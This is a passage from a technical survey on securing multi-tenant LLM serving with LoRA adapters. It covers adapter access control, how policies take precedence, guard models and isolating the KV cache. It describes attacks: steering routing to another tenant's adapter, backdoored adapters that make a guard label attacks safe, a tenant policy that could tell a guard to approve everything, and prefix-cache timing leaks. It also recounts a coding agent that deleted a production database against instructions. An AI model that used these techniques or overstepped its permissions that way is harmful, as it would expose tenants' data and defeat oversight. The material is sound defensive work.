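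A user can name an adapter or let the system choose one. If the system chooses, it compares the question with descriptions of the adapters the user is allowed to use and picks the best match. The project's tutorial, *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters*, includes a storage specialist called Charlie who isn't allowed to use the adapter for IBM's z17 mainframe. If he asks about the mainframe, the z17 adapter isn't among the candidates, and the request goes to the base model.

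This is the right order, because the content of the question affects only the choice among permitted adapters. The design keeps unauthorised users from reaching restricted adapters only if the policy is correct and nobody can reach vLLM except through the gateway, so Venkatesh and colleagues go too far in writing that such users can't reach them "under any circumstances". They also report no attempts to attack the design. The policy controls access to whole adapters, so anybody who may use the finance adapter can try to extract anything it learned. Data that only the finance director may see therefore needs its own adapter.

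Falling back to the base model suits a company that is withholding knowledge from its own staff. When a provider serves many tenants, the fallback could silently remove an adapter that is more careful than the base model, so the provider should return an error unless the tenant has agreed to the fallback.

If the gateway matched content before checking permissions, the text of a question could determine which tenant's adapter answers it. Two insurers might each have an adapter for claims, and a question about water damage could match either one. Better matching wouldn't solve this, because the question doesn't show which insurer the user belongs to. Someone could also target a particular tenant's adapter by wording a question to resemble its description.

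Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, choose adapters by content without using descriptions. Their method picks the adapter that responds most strongly to the input x, measured by the length of its correction, ‖BᵢAx‖. All the adapters share one matrix A, and the software factors each Bᵢ into QᵢRᵢ, as in the weight statistics used for screening. Multiplying by Qᵢ doesn't change a vector's length, so

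‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖RᵢAx‖

and Rᵢ is only r × r. For 1,000 rank-8 adapters in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, this reduces the work from 66 million operations to 64,000.

The method's full name is Secure and Efficient QR. "Secure" here means that nobody has to train a router on data from several protected collections. The method doesn't check who may use an adapter, so the gateway still has to do that first.

The strongest response can also come from the wrong adapter. When Fleshman and Van Durme trained ten adapters with a shared A, one of them, trained to classify encyclopedia entries, had the largest average response whatever the subject. They corrected this by scoring each adapter relative to its usual response:

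(‖RᵢAx‖ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of adapter i's response on its own training data. If a tenant doubles its adapter's B matrix, the raw response doubles. When the provider measures μᵢ and σᵢ on the finished file, they double too and the score stays the same. A tenant that supplied its own values could get its adapter chosen for requests meant for others, which is another reason to let such a method choose only among one tenant's adapters. The method can also pick a different adapter for each token and layer, so the provider should test the whole set together.

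### What the log has to show

A response may not show which adapter produced it. In IBM's system, the reply to an automatically routed request always carries the base model's name. The router's log records both the model the client requested and the one the system used, and an operator can compare it with a vLLM metric that shows when each adapter last handled a request.

A useful log entry contains the tenant's verified identity, the name the client requested, the digests of the adapter and base model that the server used, and the replica (the copy of the server) that answered. With these, the provider can find every answer that a faulty adapter produced and tell the tenant whose users received them. The digests are necessary if the weights behind a name can change, because the name then doesn't identify which weights the server used.

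The log should also include something the caller doesn't control, such as the network connection the request came from. In the hotel study, some agents used a session file that belonged to another trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. As a result, one agent that had resisted an attack appeared to have leaked data. A log that identifies callers only by their credentials will also misattribute requests made with stolen ones.

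### Withdrawing an adapter

A provider may need to withdraw an adapter because a tenant has left, a user has reported harmful answers or a new screening method has found a backdoor. Unloading the adapter straight away is the obvious response, but with a plugin that loads on demand, the next request for that name would bring it back. A safer order is:

1. Mark the registry entry as withdrawn, so that the gateway refuses new requests.
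2. Remove the adapter from the plugin's directory and from the list that servers load at startup.
3. Cancel the adapter's running requests, then unload it from every replica.
4. Clear any cache that depends on it.
5. Check each replica directly.

A provider can easily forget to remove a withdrawn adapter from the startup list, in which case a replica that starts during the next busy period will load it again. The provider also has to replace any merged copy of the model that contains the adapter and withdraw approved combinations that include it.

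vLLM has a command that empties the prefix cache, but it is available only in a development mode that the vLLM project says never to enable in production. Operators can instead clear the cache by restarting each server process in turn. Until the restarts finish, cache keys that include the adapter's exact version prevent a new version from using the old version's results.

Each replica keeps its own set of loaded adapters. Anyscale, for instance, whose software also runs on vLLM, sets the adapter limit separately for each replica. A test request sent through the load balancer reaches only one replica. If one replica in 40 still has a withdrawn adapter loaded and the balancer chooses at random, 20 test requests have about a 40% chance of reaching it, and it takes 119 to have a 95% chance. Querying all 40 replicas for their model lists is quicker and certain to include the faulty one. Red Hat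 also suggests an alert for unexpected changes to those lists, which would catch an adapter that is loaded again later.

To keep serving the tenant's users after withdrawing an adapter, the provider can restore the previous version if it has kept the file and the approval still stands. That approval covered a specific base model and server settings, so the old adapter needs a new test if either has changed. The tenant should decide in advance whether its users get the plain base model or an error if there is no earlier version.

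### Retesting after a change of base model

When the provider replaces the base model, every adapter's approval is no longer valid. The provider tested the combined weights W₀ + (α/r)BA, and W₀ has changed even though A and B have not. An adapter may still load without an error and keep its accuracy, but the provider needs to measure the refusal rate again on the new base, with and without the adapter. The same applies when the provider stores the weights at lower precision or changes which matrices the server adapts.

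For a large provider this is a substantial but manageable job. Testing 1,000 adapters with 300 harmful requests each produces 300,000 answers. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 60 million tokens, or about 38 hours at the 441 tokens per second that Punica reached on a 70-billion-parameter model. Grading and tests for false refusals and each tenant's own task take more time. The provider can start with the busiest adapters and keep the old base model running for tenants whose adapters haven't passed yet. During the changeover, the gateway has to select both the base model and the adapter, and should allow only pairs listed in the registry.

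## Enforcing provider rules and conflicting tenant policies

After the gateway matches a request to the right tenant and adapter, the service must apply the right rules. Every request is subject to the provider minimum (the safety rules that no tenant may relax) and the tenant's own written policy. A tenant's policy can conflict with the provider minimum by permitting something it forbids. Two tenants can have opposite policies on the same subject. A tenant's policy can also conflict with the tenant's own adapter, for example when the policy requires the model to decline medical questions but the adapted model was trained to answer them.

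An order of precedence resolves conflicts between a tenant and the provider, and most conflicts between tenants don't need to be resolved. Conflicts between a policy and an adapter are the hardest, because rewriting the policy doesn't change the adapter's weights.

### When two tenants' policies meet

*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives two sample alcohol policies for a tourism assistant. One applies where adults may drink and forbids helping minors get beer, while the other applies where alcohol is prohibited and forbids giving any information about alcoholic drinks. A provider can serve both from one base model because each request carries only one policy.

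*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for finding contradictions in policy documents, defines two rules as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. By this definition, a leave policy for a university's faculty and a stricter one for its temporary staff don't conflict, since they never apply to the same employee. Most pairs of tenants' policies don't conflict either, because they apply to different situations, and forcing the tenants to share a compromise would make the service worse for both.

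Policies do meet when one request comes under two of them. This happens with shared agents, shared documents and resellers.

Suppose a hospital and an insurer use one agent to settle claims. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, because a model without one may favour whoever writes more assertively or more often. The agent can't ask one person in charge, because this is what *MPAC* (2026) calls a multi-principal setting, where the parties are independent and none has authority over the others' agents. The simplest rule is that the agent may do only what both policies permit.

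Allowing an agent to do only what both policies permit works for prohibitions but can fail for duties. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes one policy that forbids an agent to send email and another that requires it to message an emergency contact when a user may harm themselves. Under this rule, the agent would not send the message. The provider should therefore put such duties in the provider minimum, where no tenant's prohibition can cancel them.

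When tenants share a document, the owner's policy should determine whether its text may reach another tenant's user, and that user's tenant should decide what the answer may contain. The permission checks that Arceo and Narsing built around document searches can enforce the owner's rule before the text enters the prompt. Instructions inside the document should have no authority over the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behavior, applies the same rule to quoted text and tool outputs.

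A reseller buys access from the provider and sells assistants to its own customers, which adds a level between the provider and those customers. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) handles any number of levels by tagging each instruction in the prompt with a privilege number, where a lower number overrides a higher one. The tags are ordinary text, so a provider that used them would have to remove any written by customers. The model would also have to follow the privilege order. Software outside the model can handle a reseller by adding one step to the procedure below.

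### An order of precedence

A workable order is provider, then tenant, then user. Each level may only restrict what the level above permits, or choose among the options it leaves open. Let P, T and U be the sets of responses that the provider, the tenant and the user's settings permit for a given request. The model may then give only responses in

P ∩ T ∩ U

Nothing in T or U can add a response that is missing from P. A reseller's rules R make this P ∩ R ∩ T ∩ U. For each request, the service does the following:

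1. It fetches the current policy of the verified tenant.
2. It works out the topic of the request and lists the kinds of response that the provider minimum permits, such as a full answer, general information or a refusal.
3. It removes any that the tenant's policy forbids.
4. It removes any that the user's settings forbid.
5. If several remain, it takes the user's choice, or else the tenant's, or else the provider's default.
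6. It adds anything that the provider minimum requires, such as the number of a crisis line.

A plain refusal always stays on the list, so the list is never empty. Step 2 is the weak point, because the wrong rules will apply if the classifier misidentifies the topic. When two topics are plausible, the service can apply the restrictions for both.

A tenant's policy may permit something outside P. The procedure would ignore that permission without notifying anyone, and the tenant might find out only when a user complained. The provider should therefore compare each policy with the provider minimum when the tenant submits it, and return it to the tenant if the two conflict.

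OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a similar order with five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions. System rules also come only from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or the user's age. Root and system rules correspond to the provider minimum, and the developer level corresponds to the tenant. Guidelines are defaults that a user can override without saying so. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

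The two schemes differ when instructions have equal authority. Under the *Model Spec*, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, which suits a user who changes their mind. In the hospital and insurer's shared agent, that rule would let whichever party wrote last overrule the other, so keeping both restrictions is safer. The *Model Spec* also has the model work out which instructions apply, while in the procedure above, ordinary software handles most of this and gives the model a short list of permitted responses.

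### A medical tenant and a children's education tenant

Suppose the provider minimum contains three rules. Nobody gets instructions for making chemical weapons. Only tenants that verify their users as clinicians can get exact medicine doses, and everybody else may get general information. Any user who seems at risk of suicide gets a crisis line number.

The first tenant runs an assistant for hospital staff it verifies. Its policy allows the assistant to give exact medicine doses but not to diagnose individual patients. The second tenant runs a homework assistant for children aged 8 to 12. Its policy allows general information about medicines but not doses.

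Suppose a nurse at a hospital, the medical tenant, asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. For this tenant, P contains an exact figure, general information and a refusal. The hospital permits all three and prefers the exact figure, so the nurse gets the figure. If the hospital has restricted student accounts to general information, a student who asks the same question gets general information.

For the children's tenant, P contains only general information and a refusal. The tenant permits both, so the assistant explains that too much of any medicine can be harmful and tells the child to ask an adult. If the school has turned off medical topics, only the refusal remains. A child who types "I am a doctor" gets the same answer, because a message in the conversation can't add anything to the list.

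| Request | Medical tenant | Children's tenant | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | Technical answer | Simple answer | Each tenant's preference |
| How much paracetamol is dangerous? | Exact figure | General warning | Provider's rule on doses, then the tenant's policy |
| What illness does this patient have? | No diagnosis, but relevant reference material | Advice to tell a parent | Tenant's policy |
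| How do I make a nerve agent? | Refusal | Refusal | Provider minimum |
| A message suggests that the user is suicidal | Crisis line | Crisis line, and advice to tell a trusted adult | Provider's duty |

The nerve agent row would stay the same even if the medical tenant's policy told the model to answer every toxicology question. The provider minimum can also set stricter rules for young users, whatever the tenant writes. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. The children in this example are younger, so the provider would need to know their ages and have rules for them.

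This settles what each user should get, but the model may produce something else. If the homework company trained its adapter on a public set of everyday questions and answers, the adapted model might give a dose despite the policy. The provider can find out only by testing the policy and the adapter together.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

Long policies are hard to compare manually. One collection that As Sami and colleagues studied had 1,755 clauses, which make more than 1.5 million pairs. Their system narrows these down in two stages. It first adds a sentence of context to each clause and retrieves similar clauses. To favour contradictory clauses over ones that are only similar, a language model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and the system moves real clauses that resemble it up the list. A model screens the resulting pairs, and the system then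 rechecks each suspect pair along with the five clauses on either side. Including these neighbouring clauses cut false alarms from 29 to 5, because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next.

On three collections, the system had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92. (F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Two alternatives, a model given whole documents at once and a standard contradiction classifier, scored at most 0.34. The researchers had written the conflicting clauses themselves in two of the collections, and accidental conflicts may be harder to find. However, the system also found five real contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies.

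IBM's policy tools, which Baracaldo and colleagues describe, are more structured. Each policy lists what a reply can and can't contain. A script flags a serious conflict when one policy permits what another on the same topic forbids. It would presumably flag the two alcohol policies, although no request is subject to both.

A provider should therefore compare only policies that can apply together, such as each tenant's policy and the provider minimum, or a reseller's policy and its customers'. For 1,000 tenants without resellers or shared agents, this takes 1,000 comparisons instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair of tenants. A person should confirm each conflict, as Baracaldo and colleagues advise.

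### How well models obey written policies

Current models usually comply when a request involves one rule, but they fail much more often when it involves several. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote policies for 30 invented companies and put them in the system prompt. The five models they tested on single-rule requests made errors 2.4% to 4.2% of the time. The same models failed 15.9% to 49.3% of the time on requests that involved several rules at once. Across nine models, the average failure rate on these requests was 33.1%, and GPT-5.5 did best at 15.9%.

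Combined rules are harder to follow than single ones. A medical chatbot, for example, may have to describe a product but decline to give personal health advice, and a customer can ask for both in one sentence. The chatbot should then answer only the permitted half. Models often gave the forbidden half or withheld the permitted half, both of which count as errors in the study. The requests were chosen to expose such failures, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer. Still, 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, so a provider can't rely on testing rules one at a time.

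A tenant might hope that a firmer system prompt would help. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight kinds of prompt on 13 models and separated two effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. If z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

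d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more requests, safe and unsafe alike. The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on c than on d′. On average, c was 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, while the average d′ for each kind of prompt stayed around 2.3 to 2.5.

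With d′ fixed at 2.4, that change in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The stricter prompt makes the model refuse more often but no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, so a tenant that tightens its prompt also needs to retest for false refusals. The evidence is weaker for the three most advanced models, which answered only about 30 requests each.

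A model may also follow the user instead of the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that they differed widely in which they followed when the two conflicted. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and obeyed the system prompt only 13.2% of the time in one set of tests. The conflicts concerned formatting and style, so the results don't show how often a user could override a safety rule, but a tenant shouldn't assume that the model will follow its system prompt over the user.

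### When an adapter carries the policy

A tenant can also train its policy into an adapter. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) compared this with putting the policy in a system prompt, using two older models with seven or eight billion weights. Each model moderated 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first deciding without a policy whether to remove or allow each item. The researchers then gave it a stricter policy and counted how many "allow" decisions changed to "remove". They did the same with a more permissive policy, counting changes the other way. Finally, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on examples labelled according to each policy.

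The table gives the share of decisions that changed.

| Model and subject | Stricter policy, prompt | Stricter policy, adapter | Looser policy, prompt | Looser policy, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 10.2% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 33.1%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate speech | 48.0% | 21.3% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B, medical | 67.4% | 49.5%* | 80.0% | 59.0%* |
| Mistral-7B, hate speech | 58.1% | 11.6% | 73.4% | 64.0% |

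The asterisks mark adapters trained on 515 to 527 examples instead of 1,500, because the researchers ran out of suitable data. For the looser medical policy, most of the remaining examples were labeled "remove", which probably taught the adapter the opposite of what the policy required.

For medical claims, the stricter policy required Llama to remove anything without clear mainstream support and, when in doubt, to remove. Llama changed only 10.2% of its earlier decisions under that policy, and an adapter raised the share to 45.2%. On hate speech, the adapter lowered the share from 48.0% to 21.3%, so by this measure it made the model less compliant with the policy there.

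However, the measure is flawed because it assumes the stricter policy should remove every item the model first allowed, including accurate health claims and inoffensive posts, which should stay according to the study's own labels. Most of the claims that Llama first allowed were accurate. Among the allowed claims labelled false or partly false, the stricter prompt changed 16% to 17% of decisions, which is better than 10.2% but still poor.

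The same correction removes most of the apparent harm from the hate-speech adapter. Of the posts it had first allowed, Llama removed 75% of the hateful ones and 88% of the offensive ones with the prompt, compared with 75% and 79% with the adapter. Nearly all of the drop in removals came from posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, of which Llama removed 37% with the prompt and 5% with the adapter. Under the policy's labels, these posts should stay up, so the adapter was more accurate on them. The comparison includes fewer than 30 hateful or offensive posts, too few to show whether the adapter made Llama worse at removing them.

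The medical adapter's gain deserves similar caution. The adapter changed about 155 decisions, but the breakdown by type of claim implies that it should have removed only about 130 of the allowed claims, so it must have removed at least 20 or so accurate ones. To avoid this problem, a provider testing a policy should count the decisions that the policy should change separately from those it should leave alone.

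### Where to put a rule

A provider can write a rule into the system prompt, train it into an adapter, give it to a guard model or enforce it in ordinary code. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested three of these methods with agents that were allowed to open a lock only under exact conditions. With the whole policy in the prompt, the rate of wrongful unlocking averaged 25% across six models and ranged from 7% to 88%. In 177 of the 183 failures, the model had looked up the facts that should have stopped it. Adding a separate language model as a checker cut the average to 18%, though one checker rejected 40% of legitimate requests. A small program that compared the recorded values with the conditions made no errors.

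The program had an advantage because the rule consisted of exact conditions. No program can use such conditions to decide whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old.

| Where the rule is | Suitable rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, preferences and guidance on any subject | The model may ignore it, and the tenant's adapter affects how the model reads it |
| Adapter | Habits that examples teach better than instructions | Every change needs new training and new tests |
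| Guard model | Rules that require a judgement about an answer or action | It misses violations, blocks some good answers and adds delay |
| Ordinary code | Permissions, identities, amounts and tool access | It can't judge meaning |

The provider's own safety adapter, discussed earlier as a repair, has the same weakness as other adapters and may also interact with the tenant's adapter.

### Is asking the model enough?

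Baracaldo criticises what she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, writing a rule in the prompt and relying on the model to follow it. A language model sometimes fails to follow rules even when nobody is attacking it, and attackers have many ways to make it fail. The method is also tempting, because any rule can be written into a prompt and will then seem to be enforced. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after it was clearly told to change nothing. Ordinary access control would have denied the agent permission to delete it.

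Part of the reply is that many important rules are too vague to express in code. Baracaldo agrees, and gives flattery as an example of behaviour that only probabilistic methods can reduce. She accepts the use of prompts to guide a model, but objects to using them for enforcement when a stricter mechanism exists.

Supporters can also point to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec but reports that newer ones comply better than older ones. It describes the model's behaviour as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring and other enforcement. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the prompt left out facts the model needed to apply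 the rules.

The two sides disagree less than Baracaldo's label suggests, since both want several layers. Her argument is convincing for rules that code can check, because even the best model in the lock experiment failed 7% of the time with the full policy in its prompt. It is also convincing where tenants bring their own adapters, because OpenAI's evidence of improvement comes from models as OpenAI trained them, and a tenant's adapter can undo some of that training. A provider therefore shouldn't let any part of its minimum depend only on the adapted model following instructions.

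### Guard models that read a policy

Most early guard models checked for a fixed list of harms. This doesn't suit two tenants with different rules, so newer guards take the policy as input along with the conversation. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard on policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some training pairs contain the same recorded action under two policies, one that permits it and one that forbids it. The guard gives a short explanation and then names the rules the action broke.

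Feng and colleagues compared several guards on their own test set of 1,000 cases and on DynaBench, an earlier set of 543. The error rates below are calculated from their published figures.

| Guard | Violations missed, own set | Good cases flagged, own set | Violations missed, DynaBench | Good cases flagged, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 27% | 45% | 31% | 9% |
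| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 42% | 25% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 74% | 8% | 98% | 0% |

Qwen3Guard was given the policy but still applied its fixed list of harms, and it missed nearly every violation in DynaBench. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on its own developers' test set, so a provider should expect higher error rates on its tenants' policies than a guard's own paper reports. GPT-5.2 is a general model, and newer general models may do better.

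These rates are high for a guard working alone. Suppose an adapted model breaks a tenant's rule in 16% of difficult requests and the guard misses a quarter of the violations. If their errors are independent, 4% of difficult requests still end in a violation. A guard that flags 3% of good answers would also block about 300 a day for a tenant whose model produces 10,000 good answers a day.

A guard can score well without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in only 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. A guard like DynaGuard might block the hospital's doses because they look dangerous, even though the hospital's policy permits them.

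How a tenant writes its policy also affects how accurately a guard enforces it. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data, was right on 96.8% of 927 prompts when the policy was in plain language. Accuracy fell to 90.7% when the same content was in a structured data format, and to 64.6% when the policy was a one-line instruction. Half the checks took more than 0.67 seconds, and the slowest 5% took at least 2.4 seconds, which users would notice.

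### Keeping the guard away from the tenant's adapter

To save memory, a provider may use the shared base model as the guard and give it different instructions. The server must then leave out the tenant's adapter when it runs the guard. Otherwise the same weights that weakened the model's refusals would also affect the guard's verdicts. An adapter could make every verdict "safe", much as Lelle's backdoored adapters labelled attacks as harmless. For the same reason, the guard shouldn't reuse keys and values that the server computed with that adapter.

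A server that doesn't merge adapters into the base model can run the guard on the plain base model, or with a guard adapter that only the provider can select. Granite Guardian 4.1, the guard that IBM's policy tools use, is instead a separate model that accepts a tenant's criteria. A separate guard uses more memory, but it avoids having a model guard itself. Baracaldo advises against that because an attack that fools the model once may fool it again. Running the guard without the tenant's adapter doesn't solve this problem.

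The guard should get the policy from the provider's registry, never from the user's message. AdaGuard puts the policy in its system instruction and marks the conversation as untrusted evidence, so that it judges any commands in the conversation rather than following them. The provider should also use separate calls to check the conversation against its own minimum rules and against the tenant's policy. If both were in one prompt, a tenant could use its policy to instruct the guard to approve everything.

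Before relying on a guard, the provider can repeat the deletion test with each tenant's policy. It can also have the guard judge the same conversation under two policies. For example, an answer that states a dangerous dose of paracetamol should pass under the hospital's policy and fail under the homework company's.

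## Isolating shared caches, schedulers and hardware

Even if every request gets the right adapter and the right policy, tenants still share memory, caches and queues. Cloud providers faced this problem earlier with virtual machines, which let several customers run separate operating systems on one physical computer. One virtual machine can't read another's memory, but the two share processor caches and the hardware that fetches data, so activity in one slightly slows the other. A customer can time its own operations and use these delays to infer what the other customer is doing.

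Giving each tenant its own GPU doesn't fully isolate tenants that share a server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on one GPU and an attacker's program on another in the same server. The program only timed its reads of its own data from main memory. When the model copied data to main memory, it competed for the same memory controller and slowed those reads. The duration of each slowdown had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the length of the model's answer. Because refusals are often short, the researchers could infer whether the model had refused, with an accuracy of up to 95.5%. An attacker could therefore learn that some other tenant's user had asked for something the model treated as harmful.

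The attack works only on a model that continually moves data to main memory. A production vLLM setup that did so in bursts didn't leak measurably. Even in favourable conditions, the full attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started models. The attacker must also run its own program on the server, which a tenant that only submits an adapter can't do. The finding matters most to a provider that also rents out GPUs, or that runs its service on a server it shares with strangers. Such a provider can ask for GPUs that use different memory controllers, which in the tests cut the slowdown from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond.

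### What a fast answer can reveal

The prefix cache is easier to exploit because the attacker needs only ordinary API access. A request that reuses cached text gets its first token sooner, so if tenants share the cache, one tenant can infer from a fast response that someone recently sent text with the same beginning. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested a 2,119-token prefix on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

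What an attacker can learn depends on how much they already know. vLLM caches text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker who knew nothing about a block would have to guess all 16 at once, from about 10⁸³ possibilities. But business prompts often follow a template. If the only unknown part is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and one request is enough to check whether the server recently handled a particular account. Addagada concludes that larger blocks make it harder to reconstruct unknown text but don't prevent an attacker from checking a specific guess.

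Heavy load can hide the timing difference. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that as requests arrived faster, queueing delays outweighed the time the cache saved, until cached and uncached requests were nearly indistinguishable. Shorter prefixes, smaller models and faster GPUs also narrowed the gap. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested an attack from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) on undefended servers. The attack recovered 92.4% of its targets on a model with 14 billion weights, compared with 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion.

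A provider shouldn't count on server load for protection, because traffic falls at night and an attacker can repeat a measurement to average out the noise. Some signals also don't depend on speed. In Yan and Zhang's tests, a different attack, based on the order in which answers came back, recovered 67.6% of its targets even on the smallest model. Commercial APIs often report how many input tokens came from the cache, and that number is just as informative when the server is busy.

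### What the cache key must contain

The server looks up each block of cached text by a key. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine computes this key by hashing the block's tokens with the previous block's key. The hash can also include the adapter's ID and a salt, an extra value that limits reuse to requests with the same salt. The vLLM project added the salt after a timing vulnerability was disclosed in 2025, but using it is optional.

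The cache key must include the adapter because cached results from one adapter are generally wrong for another. The adapter's ID alone is not reliable enough, since vLLM requires IDs to be unique but doesn't enforce it, and in-place reloading can change the weights behind an ID. After a reload, a key that contained only the ID could match results from the old weights, so the provider should use the adapter's digest.

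The prefix cache's key must include the tenant because two tenants may use the same adapter, such as a shared one for coding, or the plain base model. Cached conversations from different tenants can also match when the provider checks them all with a guard that runs on the base model without an adapter and begins with the same instructions. Activated LoRA, a kind of adapter that leaves the cached results for earlier text unchanged, allows sharing even between tenants with different adapters. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) describes a modified vLLM that saves work by reusing the prefix cache between the base model and such adapters. With this reuse, having different adapters no longer keeps tenants' cached text apart.

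Addagada derives each tenant's salt from a secret that only the provider knows:

salt = HMAC(secret, tenant)

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can compute without the secret. With the adapter's digest added, the keys become

h₀ = H(salt, adapter digest, block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

where H is the hash function. Each key depends on the one before, so the salt separates all the later blocks too. In vLLM the salt arrives as part of the request, so the gateway must overwrite any value the client supplied. vLLM also offers faster hash functions but warns that they increase the risk of two different texts getting the same key, which could leak private data. A multi-tenant provider should keep the default, SHA-256.

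### Gateways that merge their customers

A gateway can undo this separation by hiding the tenant from whoever runs the cache. Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) tested five open-source gateways that pass requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. All five authenticated customers separately, but by default none gave each customer its own credential with the model company. When customers shared a credential, one customer could detect text another had sent, on every gateway and with both companies. They found the same leak in 12 of the 28 model listings they tested on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. On one commercial route, they also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted.

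A reseller can't always solve this with more credentials. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. The alternative is a label derived from the customer's verified identity, which must reach every cache lookup and write, including those for retries and fallbacks. In one test with nested gateways, the inner gateway overwrote the label and reopened the leak that the outer one had closed.

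Sun and colleagues' method also gives a provider a simple test of its own service, if its API reports cached tokens:

1. Tenant 1 sends a long random text that nobody has sent before.
2. Tenant 2 sends the same text.
3. Tenant 1 sends it again.
4. Tenant 2 sends a different random text.

With isolated caches, only the third request should report cached tokens. If the second does too, the tenants share a cache. The third request confirms that caching was working, and the fourth rules out a counter that is always positive. The provider should run the test with both tenants on the same adapter, since different adapters could hide a missing tenant label. It should also repeat the test for every fallback route.

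### Comparing the cache defences

Full partitioning gives each tenant its own part of the cache. A secret salt has the same effect inside one shared pool of memory. Both prevent all reuse between tenants, so the server must process common text again for each one. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that partitioning lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-weight Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-weight one. In Yan and Zhang's tests on a 14-billion-weight model, partitioning and salting each lengthened the median wait by about 45%.

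vLLM's documentation describes salting as protection "without compromising performance", but that holds only when different tenants' prompts have little in common. Chu and colleagues found that reuse between users ranged from 9% in a collection of long conversations to 63% in a set of prompts for varied tasks.

A provider can recover much of the loss by starting the salt after the shared text. Suppose each prompt has 2,000 tokens of common rules followed by 119 private ones. Using measured times, Addagada estimates that the first token would then take 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. vLLM would need to be changed to do this, because its salt applies from the first block. Sun and colleagues modelled a similar split on 5,713 recorded request events and estimated that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

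SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, treats all new text as private, then uses rules and language models to decide what other users may reuse. Its protection therefore depends on recognising private text. Pennas and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of SafeKV, which failed to protect about 3% of prompts that contained secrets. It missed remarks such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveal a medical condition without naming it.

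CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who uses cached text and ignores what the text means. When a second user reuses a cached prefix, the system flags it, and from then on only the owner can reuse the cached text that follows. It protected 96% of the prompts with secrets and added 0.007 milliseconds per request. It did not protect secrets in the first block or secrets that an attacker guessed correctly on the first attempt. The second gap is more serious than its size suggests, because an attacker checking whether a certain account number is in the cache may need only one attempt.

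CacheSolidarity can also turn itself off when the server is busy enough to hide the timing difference. Because the protection adds so little overhead per request, the main reason to let it turn off is the extra cache reuse. A provider whose API reports cached tokens should leave the protection on, since server load doesn't hide that count.

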